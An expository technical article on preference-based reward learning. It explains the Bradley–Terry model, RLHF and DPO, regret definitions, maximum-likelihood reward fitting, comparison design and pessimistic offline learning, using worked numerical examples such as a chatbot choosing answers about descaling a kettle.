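# Learning rewards from pairwise human preferences: the Bradley–Terry model and regret bounds for exploration

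## Comparisons, hidden rewards and regret

Preference-based reward learning estimates how much people value things from their choices between pairs. A person sees two answers to a question, or two short film clips, and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm infers each option's reward, a number that nobody observes directly, and then looks for options with high rewards. Companies that build chatbots train them partly in this way. The underlying statistical methods are about a century old, and their first users were psychologists and people who ranked chess players.

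Inferring numerical rewards from people's choices requires an assumption about how a hidden reward affects which option a person picks, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison takes somebody's time, so a learner that can choose the next pair to ask about should choose it well. Researchers evaluate such learners by their regret, which is the reward they lose while learning compared with always picking the best option. There are several kinds of regret, and a good result on one can imply very little about another.

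### Why people compare instead of scoring

Raters rarely share a scale when they score things. One person's seven out of ten is another's five, and the same person may grade more harshly on another day. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't need a scale. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the example of choosing between two restaurants or two films. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, assume that annotators find it easier to compare a language model's answers than to score them.

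Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought comparisons into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the game score or any other programmed reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose the one that showed better behaviour. Their answers covered less than 1% of what the program did. On the robot tasks, a program trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour.

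Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience, people gave them far more consistently than they gave scores. They also tested replacing the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by the computer. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and the team thought this was probably because rewards on those tasks varied a great deal in size, which made them hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. No human gave a score in this test, so it cannot show that humans score badly, though people sometimes read it that way.

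### From a noisy judgement to a formula

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves. The same observer, shown the same two specimens of handwriting on two occasions, may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes is not fixed but fluctuates around a typical value, and that on each occasion the specimen with the stronger momentary impression wins. In present-day notation, option a makes the impression r(a) + ε(a), where r(a) is its hidden reward and ε(a) is random noise. The observer picks a over b when

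r(a) + ε(a) > r(b) + ε(b).

The formula for the probability that a wins then depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone spaced his scale so that the noise was normal. If both options have independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference between the two noises is also normal, with standard deviation 1.4142s, so a wins with probability Φ((r(a) − r(b))/1.4142s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting the formula converts a proportion of votes into a distance on the scale. If 84% of judgements favour a, it lies about 1.41s above b. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and later, in *The Measurement of Value*, described its unit as "frankly subjective".

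A different noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that ε follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and write w(a) = e^(r(a)). The impression of b then falls below a level t with probability exp(−w(b)e^(−t)), and the impression of a has density w(a)e^(−t)·exp(−w(a)e^(−t)) at t. Option a wins if its impression lands at some level t while that of b lands lower. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every t gives

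P(a beats b) = ∫ w(a) e^(−t) exp(−(w(a) + w(b)) e^(−t)) dt = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)).

Dividing top and bottom by w(a) leaves the form that machine learning uses:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a rationale for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh offered in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it is normally distributed, as Thurstone assumed. If it is the strongest of them, it usually follows a Gumbel distribution. One can use the Bradley–Terry formula without accepting this rationale, since it has many other derivations. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it without any noise, from his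 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If each option has a weight proportional to its probability of being chosen from the full set, the axiom makes the odds within any pair equal to the ratio of their weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Another route to the model, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, shows how much the model assumes. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply. If a beats b at three to one and b beats c at two to one, then a must beat c at six to one, even if nobody has compared a with c. A modest number of comparisons can therefore rank a large collection. The model also rules out rock-paper-scissors cycles, a limit that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, treat as its main weakness.

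The link function is the increasing function that turns a reward difference z into a win probability. Bradley–Terry uses the link σ, and Thurstone's model with normal noise uses Φ. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Engineers also change the link to allow for rater mistakes. Under σ, the chance of a wrong pick approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which gives the link 0.05 + 0.9σ(z) and caps every win probability at 95%.

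### What comparisons leave open, and where they go quiet

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward leaves r(a) − r(b) unchanged, so the overall level of the rewards cannot be determined from comparison data. When the options are answers to a prompt x, the level can also shift by a different amount for each prompt. Rewards r(x, a) and r(x, a) + f(x) predict the same choices for any function f, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making the rewards average zero. Doubling all rewards does change the predictions, because the scale of the noise is fixed and a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-reward option is chosen.

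How much we learn from a comparison depends on the slope of the link function, which is the rate at which the win probability changes with the reward gap. For σ, the slope at a gap z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

| Reward gap | Probability that the better option wins | Slope | One over the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

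A small improvement in one answer shows up quickly in the votes when the two answers are well matched, but hardly at all when one is excellent and the other terrible, because the excellent one was already winning nearly every vote. Measuring the gap between two given options with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 100 times the number in the last column. That is about 400 comparisons if the options are equal, 15,000 if the gap is 5, and 2.2 million if it is 10.

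The reward range, R_max, is the largest difference in hidden reward between two possible responses. The inverse slope, κ, is one over the smallest slope of the link function on that range. For Bradley–Terry it is e^(R_max) + 2 + e^(−R_max), or about e^(R_max) once the range is more than a few units. Ben Yahmed and colleagues let rewards run from −S to S, so the range is 2S, and point out that S = 5 already gives a κ above 22,000. κ appears in many regret bounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the step that converts an error in the estimated win probability into an error in the estimated reward. This step divides by the slope, so in the worst case it multiplies the error by κ.

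### A chatbot choosing between answers

Suppose many people ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle, and it has five stock answers. Each time, it gives one answer and receives a numerical reward, such as a noisy satisfaction score. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, and the answers are the arms. The chatbot has to divide its turns between the answer that has done best so far (exploitation) and answers it has hardly tried, one of which might be better (exploration). In a dueling bandit, it shows two answers instead and learns only which one the user prefers.

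Users ask different things, so the best answer depends on the prompt. A contextual bandit models this by starting each round with a context, here the prompt x. A policy π gives answer a to prompt x with probability π(a|x). A language model is a policy, since it assigns a probability to every text it could write.

In a conversation with several turns, each reply affects what the user writes next, so the conversation can be modelled as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, rewards, and a rule for the probability of the next state given the present state and action. Here the state is the conversation so far, the action is the chatbot's next reply, and the next state adds that reply and the user's response. People may then compare whole conversations instead of single replies. Most of the theory is limited to the contextual bandit, where the complete answer to one prompt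 is a single action.

### How a language model learns from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to get the reference policy, π_ref. Second, this model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward function by maximum likelihood, which means picking the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Third, they train the model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well on the fitted reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to π_ref. In the offline version, all the comparisons are collected before the third step. In the online version, the partly trained model writes new answers, people compare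 them, and the cycle repeats, so the learner can influence what people compare, which it can't do offline.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over answers drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The model's objective is then

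J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β·E[KL(π‖π_ref)],

where E stands for an average over prompts and over the policy's answers, and the KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers write η for 1/β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the fitted reward is trustworthy only for answers like those people have compared, and without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, add that preference training tends to erode skills the model already had, which the penalty limits.

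This objective has an exact solution:

π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·e^(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes

r(x, a) = β log(π_β(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β·E[KL(π‖π_β)]. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π = π_β.

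Suppose the reference policy gives answer A to the kettle question 80% of the time, with reward 0, and answer B 20% of the time, with reward 1. The solution raises the probability of B to 97% with β = 0.2, 40% with β = 1, and 23% with β = 5. A keeps some probability however small β is, and an answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero whatever its reward. Comparisons can't determine a bonus f(x) added to the reward of every answer to a prompt x, but the bonus cancels when we divide by Z(x), so equivalent rewards lead to the same policy.

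Direct preference optimization, or DPO, follows from the rearranged formula. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too large to compute. But the Bradley–Terry probability needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) drops out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Training consists of adjusting the policy π to minimise the average of

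−log σ( β log(π(a_w|x)/π_ref(a_w|x)) − β log(π(a_l|x)/π_ref(a_l|x)) )

over the collected comparisons, where a_w is the winning answer and a_l the losing one. No separate reward model remains, and no reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with most weight on the pairs that the policy's implied reward currently puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. The match with RLHF is exact on paper, where both methods find their true optimum over the same set of policies; real training runs only approximate that.

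### What counts as a loss

With a numerical reward after every round, regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the best answer's reward minus the reward of the answer given. Comparisons complicate this definition because each round has two answers. The KL penalty complicates it further because the best policy no longer always gives the best answer. The table lists the five most important versions of regret. In each, a_best is the answer with the highest true reward, a_t and b_t are the answers in round t, and the regret is the sum of the losses over all T rounds, averaged over prompts where there are prompts.

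| Regret | Loss in round t | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Average dueling regret | r(a_best) − ½[r(a_t) + r(b_t)] | both answers are the best one |
| Weak dueling regret | r(a_best) − max[r(a_t), r(b_t)] | at least one answer is the best one |
| KL-regularized regret | J(π_β) − J(π_t) | the policy equals π_β |
| Preference regret against a fixed opponent | P(a_best beats c) − P(a_t beats c), for answers c from the opponent | the policy wins as often as the best answer would |
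| Temperature-zero regret | r(a_best) − r(â_t), where â_t has the highest estimated reward | the estimate ranks a best answer first |

Average regret suits cases where the user has to put up with both answers. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that it is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which yields no information. Every informative comparison therefore adds to average regret. Weak regret suits cases where the user takes the better answer and ignores the other. Suppose three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Showing the first beside the third adds 1 to average regret and nothing to weak regret, so a learner that always shows this pair has zero weak regret while its average regret grows without limit.

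Papers measure regret in different units. Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure the loss from choosing an option as the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half, while Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure the loss in reward. The term "strong regret" also has different meanings across papers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the larger of the two losses in a round. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses it for the average of the two, and *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) uses it for a loss of 1 in every round unless the learner chooses the best option for both sides of the comparison.

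KL-regularized regret, which Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use, measures how far a policy is from π_β, not from the best answer. By the proof above, the loss in a round is exactly β times the average KL divergence from the current policy to π_β. This can differ greatly from ordinary regret. In the kettle example with β = 1, a chatbot that always gives the better answer B loses 0.90 a round because it is so far from the reference policy, while the untrained reference policy loses only 0.10. The policy π_β has no KL-regularized regret, but it gives the worse answer 60% of the time and so loses 0.60 a round by the ordinary measure, indefinitely. This is not a flaw if the penalty expresses what the developers want, but a small KL-regularized regret does not guarantee good answers when β is large. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the regret also leaves out the quality of the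 second answer in each comparison, which comes from the reference policy.

Chen and colleagues work with preference regret first and then convert it to reward regret. They fix an opponent, a policy that supplies the second answer c, and measure how much less often the learner's answers beat the opponent's than the best answers would. The loss in each round is a difference of two probabilities, so it stays below 1 however large the rewards are, and it can be estimated directly from the comparisons. But a small preference regret can correspond to a large reward regret. Against an opponent of reward 0, an answer of reward 5 wins 99.3% of the time and an answer of reward 7 wins 99.9%. If the second is the best answer, a learner that always gives the first loses 0.006 a round in preference regret and 2 a round in reward. Preference regret is informative when the opponent is about as good as the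 answers under test.

Temperature-zero regret comes from Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words, and at zero the model always takes its top choice. Kang asks only whether the answer that the fitted reward ranks first is truly the best. If the fitted reward of B in the kettle example is 0.3 when the truth is 1, B still ranks first and the temperature-zero loss is zero, even though the trained policy would give B 25% of the time and π_β would give it 40%. This measure suits uses where a reward model picks one answer out of many candidates. It doesn't count losses from the answers users saw during training, when the learner keeps collecting comparisons with a randomized policy.

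### Reading √T, log T and constant

A regret bound is a guarantee that the total loss after T rounds stays below some formula, either on average over the luck of the draw or with high probability. If the total grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero and the learner is getting somewhere. How fast it does so depends on the formula:

| Rounds T | √T | log T | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
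| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | no growth |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | no growth |

With √T regret, the learner keeps making mistakes forever, but at a falling rate. It needs about 1/ε² rounds to bring its average loss down to ε, so an average loss of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds. With log T regret, it needs 1/ε rounds multiplied by a factor that grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. For an average loss of 0.01, that factor is about 6.5, so the learner needs about 650 rounds. With constant regret, the learner's total loss never exceeds a fixed amount.

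Large constants can make regret bounds uninformative. Several of the earlier bounds that Ben Yahmed and colleagues list for linear rewards have the form κd√T, where d is the number of features that describe an option. If rewards span 10 units, a learner can lose at most 10 per round, and even with d = 1 such a bound doesn't improve on that limit until T approaches five million.

The rates also depend as much on how regret is measured as on the algorithm. For ordinary regret, √T is the best rate any learner can guarantee across all problems, although log T is possible when the best option leads the rest by a fixed margin. Wu and colleagues prove log T without such a margin, but for KL-regularized regret. Kang analyses essentially the same learning method and proves constant regret, but only for the top-ranked answer and assuming the best answer leads by a fixed margin.

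## Fitting a reward to a fixed set of comparisons

A developer often has one set of comparisons and cannot expect to get more, because collecting them took months of paid work. Many researchers think such a set can be enough. In their view, a developer who fits the reward as well as the data allow, and then avoids answers for which there is little data, does not need to seek out informative new comparisons.

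### The log-likelihood and its peak

Suppose the data consist of n comparisons, and in comparison i answer w_i beat answer l_i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and if people choose independently, the log-likelihood of a reward r is

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(w_i) − r(l_i)).

The maximum-likelihood fit is the reward that makes ℓ as large as possible. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down by the probability that the model gave to the opposite result. As in DPO, upsets move the fit most. If every option has its own separate reward, the pushes on option a add up to

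∂ℓ/∂r(a) = (wins of a) − (wins that the model expects of a).

At the peak this is zero, so the fitted rewards predict exactly as many wins for each option as it had.

A language model has far too many possible answers for each to have a separate reward. Theorists therefore usually assume a linear reward, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features of the answer and θ is a list of d unknown weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ to be the output of a pretrained language model without its last layer. Write u_i for the winner's features minus the loser's. Then

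ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θ·u_i),

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (1 − σ(θ·u_i)) u_i,

and the second derivative of ℓ in any direction v is −Σ σ(θ·u_i)(1 − σ(θ·u_i))(v·u_i)². This is never positive, so ℓ is concave. It has no false peaks, and an algorithm that keeps climbing will approach the maximum. A reward model that trains all the layers of a neural network loses this property, because its rewards are no longer linear in its weights.

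### Three options, and when a fit exists

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 70 of 100, and nobody compares A with C. The fitted reward gap between A and B is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and so is the gap between B and C. With the average set to zero, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −0.847. A should therefore beat C with probability σ(1.695) = 0.845. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9.

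Each of the two gaps has a standard error of about 0.22, so the gap between A and C has a standard error of about 0.31, and a 95% interval for A's chance against C runs from 75% to 91%. This interval assumes that the model is right. Because the model fits two gaps to two proportions, it matches them perfectly whatever the votes were, and only direct comparisons of A with C could show that it is wrong.

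A chain of comparisons must link every pair of options. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the predictions for either comparison, so the data can't show how one pair's rewards relate to the other's. Fang and colleagues explain that when the comparisons do connect all the options, fixing the average reward at zero is enough to identify the rewards. Even then, a finite fit may not exist. If A had beaten B in all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as A's reward grew, without reaching a maximum.

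Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. It uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. A unique finite fit exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, which means that one can get from any option to any other by following the arrows. Equivalently, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. The example meets this condition because B won 30 times against A, and C won 30 times against B.

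With linear rewards, the likelihood also has no maximum when some θ gives the preferred option in every compared pair the higher reward, because doubling that θ always increases the likelihood. The usual remedies are to subtract a multiple of the squared rewards from ℓ (a ridge penalty), to give the rewards a prior distribution, or to cap the length of θ, as Zhu and colleagues do. An undefeated option then gets a finite reward, but its size depends largely on the strength of the penalty or the size of the cap.

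### How accurate the fit is

Let D be the matrix (1/n) Σ u_i u_iᵀ, and measure the length of a vector v by ‖v‖_D = √(vᵀDv). If v is the error in the fitted weights, v·u_i is the error in the fitted reward gap for pair i, so ‖v‖_D is the root-mean-square error over the pairs that people compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ C·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

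where θ̂ is the fit, θ* the truth, C a fixed constant and κ the inverse slope. A small extra term, left out here, handles directions in which there are no data at all. Their lemma gives κ with half the reward range in the exponent, but the proof requires the full range. The error halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, and it grows with the square root of the number of features.

The proof compares two contributions to the change in average log-likelihood from θ* to θ̂. The first comes from the gradient at θ*, which is noise with mean zero, and raises the log-likelihood by at most about √(d/n)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D. The second comes from curvature and lowers it by at least about ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D²/κ, because each comparison contributes its squared error times the slope of σ, which is never below 1/κ. Since θ̂ has the highest likelihood, the increase must be at least as large as the decrease. Dividing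 both by ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D gives the bound.

The factor κ is a worst-case value. If all n comparisons concern one pair with a true gap of 5, the standard error of the fitted gap is √(150/n), while the bound on the error is 150C/√n. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a given accuracy from the bound therefore takes 150 times as many comparisons as are necessary in this case. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to comparisons of whole sequences of actions, where κ grows with the length of the sequence because the reward range does.

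### Which pairs to compare

The bound above concerns only pairs like those in the data. Getting accurate rewards for every option also depends on which pairs people compare. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) quantified how much this choice matters for d items with separate rewards and a set of comparisons fixed in advance. The comparisons form a graph, with a link between two items if people compare them.

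Take 101 equally good answers and 10,000 comparisons. The standard error of the fitted gap between two answers depends on the plan:

| Plan | Comparisons per linked pair | Largest standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each answer against the next | 100 | 2.0 |
| Star: one answer against each of the others | 100 | 0.28 |
| Every answer against every other | about 2 | 0.20 |

In a chain, the gap between the first and last answers is the sum of 100 smaller gaps, whose errors accumulate, while in a star any two answers are at most two links apart. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error over all items is at least of order d²/n for any plan, and that the star and the complete graph, which includes every pair, both achieve this. Expanders, which are sparse graphs where every group of items has many links to the rest, also achieve it. For a chain, a ring, or two thoroughly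 compared groups with a single link between them, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n. With 100 items, these plans can need up to 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. In their simulations, errors were lowest for the star and the complete graph and highest for the chain and the two groups.

An expander is often the practical choice, because comparing every pair even once takes d(d − 1)/2 comparisons. Random pairs also work well. Fang and colleagues report that, for a large collection, maximum likelihood recovers every item's reward once each item has been compared with on the order of log d randomly chosen others. For 100,000 items, log d is about 11.5.

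The star depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses how often each answer beats the central one to place answers that are never compared directly, which works only if a larger reward gap produces more wins in a known way. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) instead considers a model in which the better item wins with the same probability however large the gap. All items better than the central one then beat it equally often, so a star can't rank them against each other even with unlimited data. More generally, a connected graph suffices only if the link function is known. A star also does badly under Bradley–Terry if the central answer is terrible, because it loses nearly every comparison, and near-certain results carry little information.

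Shah and colleagues find that the error depends on d and n in the same way for numerical scores and comparisons, up to constant factors, even though a score seems to carry much more information than a yes-or-no choice. Which is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on how many judgements there are.

### Ranking several answers at once

Instead of comparing two answers, a person can rank K of them. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. The person picks the best answer with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of the remainder by the same rule, and so on:

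P(a_1 first, a_2 second, …, a_K last) = ∏ e^(r(a_j)) / (e^(r(a_j)) + … + e^(r(a_K))),

with the product running over j from 1 to K − 1. With the rewards fitted earlier, the order A, B, C has probability (49/79)·(21/30) = 0.43.

One can fit the rewards by maximizing this probability directly, or by splitting each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating them as separate Bradley–Terry comparisons. OpenAI used the pairwise method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true rewards, and that maximizing the full Plackett–Luce likelihood gives estimates with lower variance in large samples. In their simulations, the full likelihood's advantage was larger with nine answers per ranking than with four.

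When K answers are equally good, a full ranking of them carries as much information as 2(K − H) independent comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. That is 3.8 comparisons for four answers and 12.3 for nine, though splitting a ranking of nine produces 36 pairs. The pairs overlap, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Splitting loses little accuracy, about as much as discarding 6% of the rankings of four answers or 12% of the rankings of nine. But treating the 36 pairs as independent makes the standard errors far too small.

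Picking only the best of m answers gives as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) comparisons in the same setting, which is always less than two. This is consistent with a theorem by Shah and colleagues, in which the number of answers offered changes the error only by a constant factor. They also repeat advice from psychology to offer people no more than about seven options.

### A good fit that picks the wrong answer

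A reward model can match the comparisons closely and still lead to a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four answers, which is easy to adapt to the question of how to descale a kettle. An answer's reward depends on two features. Recommending a wire brush, which scratches the kettle, is worth −1, and stating the quantities is worth +0.1.

| Answer | Wire brush | Quantities | True reward |
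|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between answers 1 and 2. These answers differ only in the quantities, so a large n shows how much it is worth to state them very precisely. The last comparison, between answers 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the wire brush. Answer 3 is better, but answer 2 wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If answer 2 wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the wire brush's weight, so the fit makes this weight as large as the cap allows. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward then gives answer 1, which earns one unit less true reward than answer 4.

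For large n, the average loss is therefore about 0.27, and further comparisons of answers 1 and 2 don't reduce it. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Yet the fit is good by the error measure used in the previous bound. With n = 1,000 and Zhu and colleagues' cap, the fitted weight of the wire brush is about 1.4 instead of −1. This error affects one comparison in a thousand, so it adds only about 0.075 to the root-mean-square error.

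The example is extreme because the crucial pair appears only once, no matter how large the data set gets. If it made up 1% of the comparisons, the fit would eventually get the sign right. But a language model can write far more answers than people can compare, so even a large data set will leave many features almost untested. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward will also tend to find the answers whose rewards the fit overestimates. Zhu and colleagues connect their example to over-optimization, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a fitted reward. Gao and colleagues observed this pattern in 2022.

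### Pessimism and the coverage it needs

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data, and picks the policy with the best score. Zhu and colleagues count a θ as plausible if it lies within the error bound of the fit. Let f be the size of that bound, φ_π the average features of the answers that policy π gives, and v the features of some baseline answer. The lowest plausible advantage of π over the baseline is

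θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f·‖φ_π − v‖_{D⁻¹}, where ‖y‖_{D⁻¹} = √(yᵀD⁻¹y).

The first term is the fitted advantage. The second is a penalty for limited data, since ‖y‖_{D⁻¹} is large when few comparisons involve differences in the direction y.

In the kettle example, we measure each answer's advantage over answer 3. After 10,000 comparisons, the estimated value of stating the quantities is about 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, so the lower end of a 95% interval for answer 4's advantage is 0.06. Answer 1 may have a much higher fitted reward, but that depends on one lucky win. Even if the wire brush had a weight of −1, that win would happen 27% of the time, so we can't rule that weight out, and the lowest plausible advantage of answer 1 is −0.9 or worse. The pessimistic learner therefore gives answer 4. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size.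 The loss shrank towards zero when the learner was pessimistic, but not when it wasn't.

The general guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. Suppose the truth is among the plausible θ, as it is with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen policy is then at least as good as its own lowest plausible score. That score is at least as high as the score of the best policy π*, because the learner picked the highest. And the score of π* is below its true value by at most twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most

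2f·‖φ_{π*} − v‖_{D⁻¹}, with f = C·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Only the best policy's features appear here. The data must show how good answers compare with the baseline, but they need not cover bad answers, because the penalty keeps the learner away from answers with poor coverage. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward without a penalty needs coverage of every answer it might overrate. Even if the best policy has poor coverage, the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy with good coverage, since the same argument works with that policy in place of π*.

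The baseline v matters because comparisons reveal only differences between answers. If every answer has the same value of some feature, no comparison can measure that feature's weight. Without a baseline, the penalty would then be enormous for every answer, even though the unknown weight doesn't affect the choice between answers. Subtracting v from each answer's features removes the shared feature's contribution to the penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

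They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n) when the coverage term ‖φ_{π*}‖_{D⁻¹} can be as large as Λ. Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of features, the number of comparisons and the coverage. The proof uses hard cases with a small, fixed reward range, so it doesn't show that the factor κ is necessary.

### Caution in language-model training

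Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a justification for using the KL penalty instead. This substitute is reasonable if the compared answers came from the reference policy, because staying close to that policy then means staying close to the data. If the compared answers came from other models or human writers, the reference policy may often give answers that nobody has compared.

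DPO restrains the policy less than its derivation suggests. Suppose training moves half of the policy's probability for some prompt onto an answer that nobody has compared, and halves the probability of every other answer. The ratio between the winner's probability and the loser's stays the same, so the DPO loss doesn't change. An explicit KL penalty, computed on answers sampled from the policy, would reflect the shift. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a related theorem by Song and colleagues that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the data must represent the answers of every policy that training might produce. Under the same theorem, reinforcement learning that generates its own answers needs only partial coverage, meaning coverage of the best policy.

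One can also build pessimism into the DPO loss. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), whose offline version looks for a reward that fits the comparisons but gives even the best policy a low score. When written in terms of the policy, this adds a single term to the loss, which raises the probability of answers from a chosen calibration policy. For linear rewards and N comparisons with sufficient coverage, VPO's shortfall in reward shrinks at the rate 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards.

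### Faster rates on easy problems, and a limit for fixed data

The 1/√n rate is a worst case, and many problems are easier. An error in the fitted reward matters only if it changes which answer ranks first, which is unlikely when the best answer is far ahead. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with a margin condition, which limits the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a rival with probability below ½ + t. That share may be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means fewer near-ties.

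If the squared error of the fitted reward is E, the average loss from always giving the top-ranked answer is then at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). For E = 0.001, E^(1/(3−2α)) is 0.1 with no margin condition (α = 0), is about 0.03 at α = ½, and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. The bound holds for any method of fitting the reward, but E includes errors on answers that people seldom compare, so the bound depends on the broad coverage that the kettle example lacks.

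Luo and colleagues also bound E for neural networks, without assuming that rewards are linear. These bounds are weak unless the reward depends on very few inputs. For a reward with ten inputs and two bounded derivatives, halving the guaranteed loss takes 128 times as much data in the most favourable case, as α approaches 1, and about two million times as much with no margin condition. Zhu and colleagues also bound the loss for nonlinear rewards, but their bound includes an error that doesn't vanish with more comparisons. The strong offline guarantees are therefore mainly for linear rewards with fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with the rest of the model.

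Two other results do not require pessimism. Kang proves that temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons for a fixed class of possible rewards with a clear best answer. Wu and colleagues analyse plain maximum-likelihood fitting offline under the KL-regularized objective.

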